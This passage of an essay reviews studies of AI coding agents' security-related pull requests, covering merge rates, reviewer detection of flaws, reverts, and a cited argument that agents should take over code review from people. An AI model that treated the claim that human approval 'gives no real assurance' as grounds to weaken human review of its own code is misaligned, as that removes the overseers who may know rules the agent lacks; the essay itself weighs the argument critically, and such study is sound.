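Description length explains most of the gap between the agents' two merge rates, although Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are especially cautious when an agent changes something related to security. Three-quarters of the agents' security requests had long descriptions, compared with 29 per cent of their other requests, and projects merged requests with long descriptions less often whatever they were about. If the other requests had had the same mix of lengths as the security requests, projects would have merged about 66 per cent of them, and the gap would have been about 5 percentage points instead of 16.

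Security requests also took longer to decide, with a median of almost four hours, compared with seven minutes for other agent requests. For non-security requests from OpenAI's Codex agent, which wrote most of the collection, the median was about one minute, too little time to review much code. It's impossible to tell from the time stamps whether the person who gave Codex the task had already looked at the result before opening the request, or whether nobody looked at all.

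A low merge rate would be good for security if reviewers were rejecting the flawed requests. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, scanned 675 security-related requests for weaknesses that each one added. Converting their percentages into requests gives these counts:

| | Merged | Rejected | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner finding | 51 | 29 | 24 |
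| No new finding | 303 | 190 | 78 |

Among requests with a decision, reviewers rejected 36 per cent of those with a new finding and 39 per cent of those without. If rejecting a request counts as flagging it, d′, which measures how well reviewers told the two groups apart, is about zero. The data are still consistent with reviewers rejecting requests with a new finding up to 9 percentage points more often. Some of the findings must be false alarms, which reviewers may have been right to ignore. The open requests had the highest share of findings (24 per cent), so some reviewers may have left doubtful code waiting instead of rejecting it.

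Rejections often have little to do with flaws in the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier work in which the main reasons were abandonment by reviewers, duplication of other work, and failed builds or tests. In another study, most rejected pull requests had no comments on specific lines. Acceptance also varies by project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that projects that had merged few earlier agent requests accepted 33 per cent of agents' attempts to speed up software, while projects that had merged nearly all of them accepted 84 per cent.

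The evidence on what happens after merging favours some agents but not others. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found that projects undid 6.1 per cent of Codex's merged changes within 90 days, compared with 11.5 per cent of people's changes and 14.5 per cent of changes by Devin, another agent. But someone has to notice a problem before undoing a change, and a flaw that leaves the program working may go unnoticed for much longer than 90 days.

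### Which earlier findings apply to agents

Tests of ordinary behaviour miss the same security flaws whether a person, an assistant or an agent wrote the code. Leaving security out of the prompt also has the same effect with an agent as with an assistant. The professionals observed by Bappy and colleagues were using an agent, and none of them mentioned security in their first prompt. In Andročec's experiment, two agents produced code with fewer scanner findings when the prompt included security requirements.

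The results on code review probably also apply to whole changes written by agents, though the detection rates may be lower. In the second experiment by Braz and colleagues, most reviewers who weren't reminded about security missed the MD5 hash in only 160 lines. The median Claude Code pull request in Kraishan's data changed 495 lines. People probably miss more in a larger change, but the experiment by Braz and colleagues didn't vary the amount of code.

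It is much harder to say whether agents make people overconfident. The studies by Perry, Mousavi and their colleagues measured people's confidence when using assistants that suggest code, rather than agents, and their results conflict. Developers might be more confident in code when an agent reports that it passes tests, but less confident when the change is too long to read.

The acceptance rates for planted flaws don't carry over to whole changes written by agents either. The developers studied by Oh and colleagues had asked for a short piece of code and could see all of it. Anthropic's testers faced something closer to an agent's normal work, but the researchers planted a dangerous command, which does its damage when it runs. A flaw like an insecure password hash is different because it can stay in a program for years without anyone running anything unusual.

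### Agents that review their own work

*The End of Code Review* (2026) disputes the assumption above that people are an important safeguard. It argues that human reviewers miss deep errors and can't keep up with the amount of code that agents write, so agents should take over the reviewing. On this view, having a person approve each change gives no real assurance.

Kraishan searched added code for eight kinds of suspicious pattern, such as passwords written into the program, and found at least one in 2.9 per cent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 per cent of people's. The agents' rate may be lower because they write more cautious code or because people give them simpler tasks. It also varied among agents, from 1.6 per cent for Cursor to 9.5 per cent for Claude Code, whose pull requests were far larger. A search for patterns can't find a missing access check, the kind of flaw that Deng and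 colleagues found most often.

Their audit is better evidence for the argument, because AI agents did most of the searching. After the researchers removed duplicates, the agents had reported 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent then tested whether an attacker could exploit each one and kept 1,287, of which the human reviewers confirmed 1,186. When two outside researchers audited 20 of the projects, they found nothing the agents had missed. Many of the applications could therefore have been much safer if their owners had ordered a similar audit before putting them online.

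That took four separate audits per application with instructions to look for vulnerabilities, far more than an agent does when testing a feature it just wrote. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, Kimi-K3 added 33 checks to the archive import and still used the unsafe YAML loader. An agent that overlooks a risk while writing the code may also leave it out of the tests.

Whether human review still helps depends on which flaws the agent leaves behind. Suppose a change contains ten flaws and a person would find five of them. If the agent's own review removes eight, the code is safer than with human review alone, even if the person stops looking, because two flaws remain instead of five. But if the flaws break rules that nobody has told the agent, such as which customer details are private, its review might remove only one. If the person has stopped looking, the other nine remain, even though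 that person may be the only one who knows the rules.
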